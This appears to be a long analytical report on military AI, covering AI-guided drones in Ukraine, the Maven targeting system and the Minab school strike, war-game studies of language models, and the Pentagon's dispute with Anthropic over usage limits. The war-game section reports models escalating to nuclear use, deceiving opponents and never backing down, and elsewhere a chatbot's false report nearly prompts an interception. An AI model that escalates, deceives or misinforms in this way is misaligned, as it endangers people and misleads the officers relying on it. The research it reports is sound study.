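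In the most specific estimate, Kirichenko says guidance raised the accuracy of FPV strikes from 30–50 percent to around 80 percent. If that is right, each drone is 1.6 to 2.7 times as likely to hit. Ukraine's drone output grew at least fivefold between 2023 and 2025, so larger numbers probably contributed more to the total number of hits than software did over that period. But the two effects multiply, so an army with twice as many drones, each twice as likely to hit, would score four times as many hits.

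The 80 percent figure is unlikely to describe the average drone. Ukraine's 819,737 confirmed strikes in 2025 equal about 27 for every 100 FPV drones it received. The comparison is rough because bomber drones, which can fly many missions, made some of the strikes, and some FPV drones were still in storage at year's end. But if most drones had carried guidance that worked 80 percent of the time, the ratio would probably be higher. Many of the first AI targeting systems did not work well, according to The Strategist. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law sells guidance modules, says the industry still needs standard tests of how AI drones perform in battle.

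Machine guidance makes the most difference where radio links are unreliable. In the summer of 2026 Ukraine used drones that could lock on to a target by themselves to attack Russian supply lines more than 100 kilometres behind the front. Tucker's *How Ukraine won the first great robot war* (2026) describes Ukrainian forces combining air and ground robots that summer to recapture territory with fewer soldiers at risk. The war was still going on in December, so the title was premature. By then the advantage from the lighter supply-line drones had also faded. A Ukrainian officer cited by Kryzhanivska said that neither army could still disrupt logistics with such drones, which carry warheads of up to 5 kilograms.

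A person still chooses the target in most attacks, though nobody has published a percentage. In 2025 CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* described full autonomy as an aspiration and human oversight as critical to decisions to attack. In June 2026 Komersant's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets* still reported that an operator picks both the target and the moment of attack for most combat drones. That September the Ukrainian news agency УНН concluded in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* ("Without GPS and constant communication") that AI could help a drone navigate and recognise targets under jamming, but could not fully replace its operator.

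This may not last. Zelensky has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as early as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

### Claims of fully autonomous attacks

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said that Ukraine had already let drones kill without human control. According to Kokhanovskyy, Ukrainian forces sent ten drones towards Russian positions near Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine, and switched them to a "Terminator mode". The drones cut their communications, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers without anyone approving the attacks. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that, if confirmed, this would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat.

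The evidence is thin because the claim comes from one person, who works in the industry that sells such weapons, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. The date is also unclear. Most accounts put the test around mid-2024, but Komersant places it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and the main one near Bakhmut was in 2023. A drone that cuts its link may leave no video or operator's log, so the claim is hard to confirm or refute.

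Ukraine officially bans what Kokhanovskyy described, which is drones choosing and attacking people with full autonomy in the final stage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*. But other officials at the press conference where Kokhanovskyy spoke indicated that the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. One academic quoted in the coverage inferred that the test must have shown that keeping people involved was more effective, because otherwise Ukraine would have used full autonomy more.

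Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. Ukrainian specialists who examined V2Us recovered in October and November 2025 found a computer powerful enough to recognise objects in video, but no modem or other means of communicating with an operator. The software reportedly searches for targets and chooses among them.

If a drone has no modem, nobody can steer it or call it off after launch. But it could still be flying to preset coordinates, as some missiles do, so the case for autonomy depends on the software and on how the drones behaved in the air. Most of this evidence comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in making Russian weapons look reckless, though Bondar also drew on Russian online channels and outside experts.

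In May 2025, a group of seven V2Us reportedly left its planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. But V2Us recovered that June and July still had modems, so an operator might have been involved in the May attack. Bondar suggests that the drones keep formation by recognising markings painted on each other's wings, but calls this an inference. Kempkey and her co-authors wrote in August 2026 that no one had yet fielded fully autonomous swarms.

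Kryzhanivska writes that the drones that struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 had autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. A drone that can do this may not have done so in a particular attack.

Manufacturers also exaggerate. The Russian company ZALA Aero publicised a Lancet strike on a fast-moving Ukrainian naval drone, and the upgraded Lancet's reported abilities suggested that AI had been decisive. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought a person had probably steered the Lancet to the end. Another Russian company, Kronshtadt, had promoted drone swarms since 2021, but Bondar found no evidence that any had reached the front. Russia has probably used some weapons that choose their own targets, and Ukraine may have done so at least once. Such attacks still appear to be a small part of the drone war.

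### How the weapons spread

The war has drawn China, Russia, Iran and North Korea closer. Kempkey and colleagues describe a "learning community" whose members share battlefield lessons, develop weapons together and help each other evade sanctions. China supplies an estimated 80 percent of the critical electronics in Russian drones. Iran provided the Shahed design, and lessons from its use in Ukraine have gone into systems Iran later gave to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon. North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to the Russian factory zone that builds these drones.

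Bondar examined data on 705 AI-relevant components, such as processors, memory and sensors, from Russian unmanned systems. More than half came from companies based in the United States, and less than 9 percent from China. Russia could still depend on China for other parts if China mainly supplies simpler electronics. The findings also suggest that this exchange involves cheap drones and parts more than advanced AI. The parts that run AI software are mostly ordinary commercial products, which makes their export hard to control.

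European governments have responded mainly with money for drones. TechRadar reports a $1.1 billion drone deal between Ukraine and the European Union (EU), and УНН reported in September 2026 that Ukraine had received €3.3 billion from the EU to buy missiles and drones. The two sums may overlap. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Produce Over 7 Million Drones in 2026* reports that Ukraine said it needed far more, $120 billion, for defence in 2026 and planned to cover half of that from its own budget and EU loans.

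It is much less clear how much Europe is spending on military AI for its own forces. NATO's target of 5 percent of GDP sets no separate amount for AI or drones, and the 16 percent rise in military spending in Central and Western Europe in 2025 covered everything from salaries to tanks. Europe is arming quickly, partly because of Russia, but these figures do not show that AI accounts for much of the spending.

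Drones have been deadly in Sudan's civil war, although there is little sign of AI there. At least six foreign states support the sides in the war, according to Kempkey and colleagues. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) cites a Sudanese official's claim that a single drone attack killed more than 150 people. In November 2026 the United Nations reported that drone attacks over one weekend had killed at least 19 people, 10 of them children. None of these reports mentions machine guidance.

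Criminal groups have taken up drones too. Kempkey and colleagues cite a rise in drone attacks by Mexican cartels from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. People linked to cartels later reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones, but the attacks had begun to increase before then. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that human skill, not knowledge of AI, had so far passed from war zones to such groups.

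Kempkey and colleagues consider it "close to certain" that wars like the one in Ukraine speed up the development and spread of military AI. They call the effect on the chance of war between great powers "genuinely open". They argue that the risk could rise because each side will fear waiting if AI seems to favour the attacker, and because faster weapons leave less time to think in a crisis. Arms races have also gone with war most often when the countries were established rivals, as the United States and China are.

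They also acknowledge doubts about whether this is a true arms race and whether arms races cause wars. Another objection is that drones may favour the defender, because they have inflicted very heavy losses on massed attacks by armoured vehicles.

Events in Ukraine support both sides of the argument about attack and defence, because the same kind of guidance can stop an assault in one place and help a surprise attack in another. Near the front, drones have made it very hard to advance. But according to Business Insider, Ukraine says the drones it smuggled into Russia for Operation Spider's Web could use AI to find and strike aircraft if they lost their signal. The first half of Kempkey and colleagues' argument is well supported, and American officials did point to Ukraine when they explained their own drone request, but the second half remains a plausible theory.

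### A race in wartime

Wallace designed his test for states that were not yet fighting each other. In peacetime, most of the weapons a state buys add to its stock. In Ukraine, the armies use up drones almost as fast as factories make them, so output can rise steeply while stocks stay low.

Ukraine's drone output is growing abnormally fast. It rose by 175 percent in 2024 and at least 80 percent in 2025, and the plan for 2026 would add about 75 percent. But these figures are for drones, not spending, and they started from a small base. Russia's growth rate can't be calculated from a single total. Ukraine's overall military spending grew by more than Wallace's threshold of 10 percent in 2025, but Russia's did not.

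The rivalry is plainly the main cause, and the record of moves and countermoves is stronger evidence of this than the American or Chinese budgets. But the pair does not fit Wallace's test neatly, because Russia has a much larger economy and population and Ukraine relies heavily on foreign money. Commercial interests also contribute, since Ukrainian companies want export customers and Russia's drone strategy has civilian as well as military goals.

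AI probably accounts for a small share of Ukraine's drone spending. The cheapest guidance module from The Fourth Law costs $150. Fitting one to each of the 7 million drones planned for 2026 would cost about $1.05 billion, less than 6 percent of Ukraine's 2025 drone budget. The share could be higher, because better modules cost more and this estimate excludes research. The software also matters more than its cost suggests, because a cheap module can save a drone that would otherwise be lost to jamming.

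Drones have clearly changed how people die in this war, but they may not have made it deadlier overall. Ukraine's drone output grew by at least 80 percent in 2025, while SIPRI's count of deaths in the war rose by 6 percent. Drones probably killed some people whom artillery would otherwise have killed. Soldiers have also adapted. Shekhovtsov describes both armies moving in small groups because drones watch the ground around them, which makes breakthroughs almost impossible and helps prolong the war. Long-range drones have exposed civilians far from the front to attacks on homes, hospitals and power supplies. Deen reports that attacks left some 80,000 households and businesses without heat. AI guidance could help such drones hit military targets more precisely, but it could also help more of them reach cities.

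Wallace's test would apply more directly after a ceasefire. Russia aims to produce 130,000 large drones a year by 2030 and expects to need a million drone specialists by then. Ukraine wants to double its capacity. If both governments kept expanding production after the fighting stopped, the drones would pile up instead of being used, and the two countries would be in a peacetime arms race.

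## Choosing targets with AI: from Project Maven to the war with Iran

In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets. They used the Maven Smart System, software that gathers intelligence, suggests targets and matches them with weapons. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* puts the number of targets at ten times what was possible without the software. Maven is used when a military decides what to attack, whereas AI in Ukraine mostly steers a drone to a target that a person has already picked.

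Faster target selection makes war more destructive if it increases the number of attacks by a larger factor than it reduces the error rate. If a force attacks 100 targets and 10 percent of them are mistakes, it carries out 10 wrong strikes. If software then lets it attack 1,000 targets and cuts the error rate to 3 percent, it carries out 30 wrong strikes, three times as many as before, even though its accuracy has improved.

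### How a decision-support system works

Maven begins by collecting data from sources such as drone video, radar and intercepted signals. At US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 sources in 2024. Analysts used to move between eight or nine systems, sometimes carrying printouts from one terminal to another. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said analysts spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

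Computer-vision models search the images for objects such as vehicles and put a yellow box around each one. An analyst confirms or corrects the label. When a user selects a target, the software compares the distance, fuel and time to strike for the aircraft and missiles that could hit it. A person then orders the attack and watches the result on the same screen. In late 2024 the system gained a language model, Anthropic's Claude. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can now ask for lists of targets by type, rank them by importance and get a new list once damage reports come in.

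People therefore make at least two decisions, which require different knowledge. An analyst who confirms that a box contains a truck has not established whose truck it is. An officer who approves a strike needs to know what the target is used for, who is nearby, and whether the military gain justifies the expected harm to civilians. This last judgement is the law of war's test of proportionality. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) argues that heavy reliance on computer models can displace it, because judging proportionality depends on context that a numerical score leaves out.

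Errors can also build up across steps. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety researcher, told Democracy Now! that the AI systems used at each stage have very low accuracy and feed into one another. Even if three steps were each right 90 percent of the time, and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73 percent of the time. Careful human review between steps would raise that figure.

### Project Maven from 2017 to 2026

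The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. The military introduced Maven's software in Iraq, Syria and Somalia that December, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir replaced it.

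Project Maven's first models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10 percent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises the investigation.

People can also misjudge what the software correctly detects, as may have happened in October 2019 during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat. He said they were farm labourers driving home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

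Airwars compared alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived with those in the two years after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so roughly two-thirds of the increase came from the larger number of strikes and one-third from strikes becoming deadlier. Neither part is clearly due to AI. Shortly before Maven arrived, the Trump administration had loosened the rules requiring near certainty that civilians would not be harmed, and had let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Still, the figures count against the claim that the software made strikes safer, since they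 show no improvement.

The system has spread quickly since. A May 2024 contract extended it to thousands of users at five of the military's main commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). It had more than 20,000 users a year later and more than 100,000 by September 2026, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, wrote that Maven would become a "program of record", a status that brings long-term funding. Poland signed its own contract in November 2026 (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

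Maven is a small part of the US defence budget. For 2027, the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related network, about 0.15 percent of the $1.5 trillion defence request.

### Israeli systems in Gaza

The Israeli military has used at least two target-selection systems in Gaza. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender reportedly marks people as suspected militants. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that the military had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new system produced 100 a day.

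Most of what is known about Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, which interviewed six intelligence officers. According to these officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. A sample check had found it wrong about 10 percent of the time. Officers nevertheless spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They said the military allowed each strike on a junior militant, often at his home, to kill between 5 and 20 civilians.

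If those figures applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake, and reviewing every name would have taken about 206 hours. The Israeli military denies the central claims. It says that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that officers assess every strike to limit harm to civilians.

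Even when AI helps to find the right person, the attack can kill many civilians. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Israel had used an AI tool for analysing phone calls to help locate Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander. The strikes that followed killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. That toll depended on how he was attacked and how many civilian deaths commanders would accept.

### The campaign against Iran

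The White House said that American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran. The Gaza figures in the table come from The Guardian's reporting in December 2023.

| Campaign | Targets attacked | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel in Gaza, 2014 | 5,000–6,000 | 51 | 98–118 |
| Israel in Gaza, from October 2023 | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |
| United States in Iran, from February 2026 | 13,000 | 38 | 342 |

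The pace in Gaza was about four times that of 2014, but Israel's war aims had also changed, so AI cannot explain the whole difference. AI's role in the Iran campaign is clearer. Maven supported almost all of the American strikes, according to Foreign Policy in Focus's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), which cites Reuters. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells Maven, called the war the first large combat operation "really driven" by AI, in an interview described in Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026). Palantir and the Pentagon both declined to discuss with Al-Monitor (2026) how Maven performed in the war.

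The bombing was probably limited by aircraft, missiles and commanders' choices rather than by the supply of targets. An opinion piece published by Rudaw cites a Washington Post report that Maven could process 5,000 targets a day with language models, up from fewer than 100 before AI. American forces struck far fewer, and after three weeks the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 a day. A military with more cheap drones could attack more of the targets that AI suggests.

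Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said in March that humans would always make the final decision to shoot, and that AI could cut processes that took hours or days to seconds, RTÉ reported. No public figure shows how long American officers spend on each target. The first day's strikes averaged one every 86 seconds, but that rate does not measure review time, because many people worked in parallel and planners had chosen some targets in advance.

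### The school in Minab

Two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the war. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) describes the fullest account, a Bloomberg investigation based on information from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review.

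American databases listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, although it seems to have been walled off from the neighbouring base by 2017. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and the software recommended it as a target for the first day.

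Some users apparently expected Maven to flag outdated records, though it is unclear why. Work on target lists that had once taken hours now took minutes, and the demand for an overwhelming opening attack left less time for further checks. Staffing on the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams had also fallen by about 90 percent in recent years, and CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site before the launch.

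Much of this is disputed or unconfirmed. Officials speaking to The New York Times in March blamed human error and said new technology was unlikely to have been the cause. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. President Trump said in March that he thought Iran had hit the school. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The Pentagon says the incident is still under investigation, although members of Congress have been demanding its findings since July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

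According to Bloomberg, the mistake came from a bad record, not from AI, and the record might have led to the same strike without Maven. But the software seems to have given people a reason not to check the record, even though it had been wrong for years and a few minutes with an online map could have exposed the error.

### More bombing or fewer mistakes

The same software could have caught the error. Palantir has since added a feature that searches the intelligence behind a target for contradictions, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the feature had already found some. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a related tool that checks the area around a target against lists of protected sites. Those lists can be out of date, so Palantir suggests adding phone locations and recent photographs. The protection depends on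 commanders, who decide how wide an area to check, against which data and how often.

Whether automation leaves more time for checking depends on how a military uses the time saved. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American army corps using Maven matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If Cukor's 3 percent applied to the older cell, its 2,000 people did as much analysis as 60 full-time analysts. Even if the software gathered all the data, the new cell could do the work of at most 20. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that an army can become much more efficient while giving each target less human thought.

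People may also stop questioning a system that is usually right, a tendency known as automation bias. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) warns that the standard of civilian protection could fall as states come to treat a system's probabilities as legal assessments. If the Israeli officers' account is accurate, the 20-second reviews they described would be an extreme case.

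The faster campaign in Iran has not saved lives by ending the war sooner, as it in principle could have. Fighting continued almost nine months after the first strikes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former American official, as saying that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

Better records could settle much of this argument. For each strike, a military would need to log whether AI suggested the target, how long people reviewed it, what they changed, how many civilian deaths they expected and how many an investigation later found. Researchers could then compare strikes on similar targets, under the same rules, with and without AI. The rejection rate alone would not be enough, because reviewers might reject few suggestions either because the software is good or because they are careless. Militaries could check which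 by planting false targets among the real suggestions in exercises, as airports do when they test baggage screeners with images of fake weapons.

Outsiders cannot do any of this at present. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and may not even record it, according to Newswav's *'We want to use it for everything'*. One exception is the February 2024 strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Airwars reports that CENTCOM's chief technology officer said Maven had helped to identify those targets. The military later admitted that the strikes had killed a civilian.

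### Competition in speed

Iran had no known equivalent of Maven, so the United States was not speeding up to match Iran. The argument that competition in speed pushes people out of decisions applies when both militaries have such systems. As Scharre describes it in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, people and machines together usually make the best decisions, but machines alone are faster. If one side gains time by automating a step, the other must do the same or react too late. Each change makes sense to the side that makes it, but both end up with less control over their forces.

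Some Chinese scholars call the point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions a battlefield "singularity", and American writers call the result "hyperwar". Political leaders might then struggle to stop a war, because their own forces would be acting faster than the leaders could decide.

Scharre compares this to automated share trading, in which programs buy and sell within milliseconds. Each firm wants to be faster than its rivals, but their programs can react to one another and cause a "flash crash". On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 9 percent and recovered most of the loss, all within about half an hour. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades, but armies could not undo a missile strike in the same way. Regulators responded to the crash with "circuit breakers", which halt trading when prices move too quickly. Armies have no such regulator,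 so governments would have to agree on a pause themselves.

The argument applies better to some military tasks than to others. Seconds matter in shooting down a missile, but a bridge or a headquarters will usually still be there after an hour's review. Commercial pressure may obscure this difference. One speaker at a Palantir event argued that a system able to cut the process from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. Buyers who accept this may shorten reviews even where no enemy forces them to.

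An incident in spring 2026 came closer to the danger Scharre describes. An analyst with American special operations forces used a chatbot and got a false report that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. CNN reported that aircraft for a planned interception were already in the air when further checks exposed the mistake. A faster process might not have left time for those checks.

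### War games with language models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues also tested how language models behave when they make the decisions in a crisis. The models ran eight fictional countries over 14 simulated days. Each country could choose from 27 actions, from diplomatic visits to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tried five models in three scenarios: an invasion, a cyberattack and a neutral start.

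Most of the models escalated even from the neutral start. They tended to build up their forces in response to one another, which the researchers called arms-race dynamics, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most erratic was a version of GPT-4 without the additional training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm. It gave "We have it! Let's use it" as one of its reasons for a nuclear attack.

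Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 two-player games totaling 329 turns. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and they could signal one intention and act on another. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games, though full strategic attacks were rare. No model ever gave in or withdrew, and at most they reduced the violence. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to comply. GPT-5.2 was cautious in open-ended games but much more aggressive in games with a deadline.

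These percentages do not estimate how likely a real war is. Twenty-one games are a small sample, and their rules affected the results. For instance, accidents could make an action more severe than the model had chosen. A model in a game has no citizens to lose, and it may be imitating the fiction and strategy books in its training data, where crises often end in war. Real leaders have advisers, allies and doubts about their intelligence reports, and none has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. The models' instructions and settings also affect escalation, which fell substantially when Elbaum and Panter made simple changes to them and reran the 2024 game in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025).

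*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared the choices of 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China with those of language models simulating teams of such experts. The two groups often made similar choices, but the models could be more aggressive and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario.

Officers may ask a language model for options during a crisis and have little time to question the answer. That risk is more immediate than a model deciding whether to go to war, which no government is known to allow. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude suggested hundreds of targets during planning for the attack on Iran, so models already give narrower advice. To measure how a model's advice affects decisions, researchers would need to give it to some officers but not others in a simulated crisis and compare their choices.

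## Limits on the military use of AI models: the Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic let the American military use its Claude model, which was built into the Maven Smart System, to analyse foreign intelligence and run offensive cyber operations, but its terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products because Anthropic would not drop those two limits.

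Critics of arms races often argue that states become less careful once they believe they are in one. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is a useful test of that claim, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had made it official policy seven weeks earlier that the United States was in such a race.

### Hegseth's AI strategy

In a strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Hegseth wrote that military AI was "going to be a race for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". He added that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he did not estimate either risk. Alignment is the degree to which a model does what its makers and users intend.

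Hegseth ordered that the military be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in statute, and Hegseth wants to remove obstacles in testing, certification and contracting. Offices must report each month on how fast they deploy AI, and exercises that make no meaningful use of it may lose funding. All new AI contracts were to allow "any lawful use" within 180 days, by early July. According to the Department of War's *Release of the War Department’s AI Acceleration Strategy*, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told the department to match the speed of private AI companies.

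Hegseth did not name a rival country in the strategy, and he wrote that the United States was already ahead.

### What each side wanted

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) has the fullest account of the negotiations between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The negotiations began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give its three million staff access to commercial models. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance.

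Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because it thought Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, it argued that AI allowed practices that existing law had not been written to address. For example, software could combine thousands of lawfully held records into a detailed profile of one person. Better models might remove the objection to autonomous weapons, but the objection to surveillance would probably remain until Congress changed the law.

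Both limits were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the military used the model. The Pentagon had worked under these limits for some time, during which it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. It was hard to reconcile calling Anthropic a danger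 to national security with compelling its help because it was essential to that security.

Amodei replied publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. Trump announced the ban shortly before the deadline. Hegseth then ordered the designation and told every military contractor to end all business with Anthropic. The Pentagon itself would keep using Claude for up to six months while it found a replacement.

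### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth mainly argued that military decisions belonged to the president and the American people, not to "unelected tech executives", and he accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". This is a serious argument, because Congress and the courts can check a defense secretary and voters can replace a president, but the public has no such power over a company's directors. If every supplier set its own limits, commanders would also have to keep track of different rules for each piece of software.

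Michael added a practical objection, saying that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits only if officials called the company for permission at the time. An officer under attack might not be able to wait for an answer. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

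Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, makes a more limited case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of essential software leaves the military uncertain whether the software will be available when needed.

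Anthropic agreed that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. It said it had never objected to a particular operation and was drawing on its knowledge of how its models fail. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon's argument is therefore a good reason to buy a different model, but a much weaker reason to bar every defence contractor from dealing with Anthropic.

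Pentagon policies such as Directive 3000.09, as well as the law, restrain autonomous weapons in the United States. Hegseth's strategy requires officials to bring existing AI guidance into line with it, so "any lawful use" could come to permit more even if Congress did nothing.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the company challenged each in a separate court.

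| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the law on the armed forces | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Court | District court, Judge Rita Lin | Court of appeals, three judges |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Main reason | The government was punishing a critic | The secretary may weigh the risks of a new technology |

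Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The government's evidence was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But Lin found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon or a contractor has installed it. The Pentagon also tests each replacement before using it. The government then argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version.

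Lin did not believe that officials feared sabotage. The day after the designation, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. By April several agencies were discussing how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and also struck down Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose its suppliers.

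The appeals court in Washington was more deferential. In April it refused to suspend the other designation, citing the "active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, called Hegseth's decision a spectacular overreach. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority that upheld the designation, warned that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could cause operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

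A model might refuse a task because of its training, so this concern applies even if Anthropic has no hidden switch. But the government had conceded in the San Francisco case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The concern also supports part of Anthropic's position, since a language model that is too unpredictable to rely on in an operation arguably should not control a weapon without supervision.

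On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in late November, with one designation upheld and the other struck down. Both cases concern how the government may treat a company that sets limits on military AI, so neither is likely to settle what those limits should be.

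### What rival companies did

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the deal's reported "safety layer" as "safety theater". Amodei runs a competitor, so his description is not neutral. Under Hegseth's strategy, any company signing an AI contract after early July would presumably have had to accept "any lawful use", though it could still build safeguards into the model.

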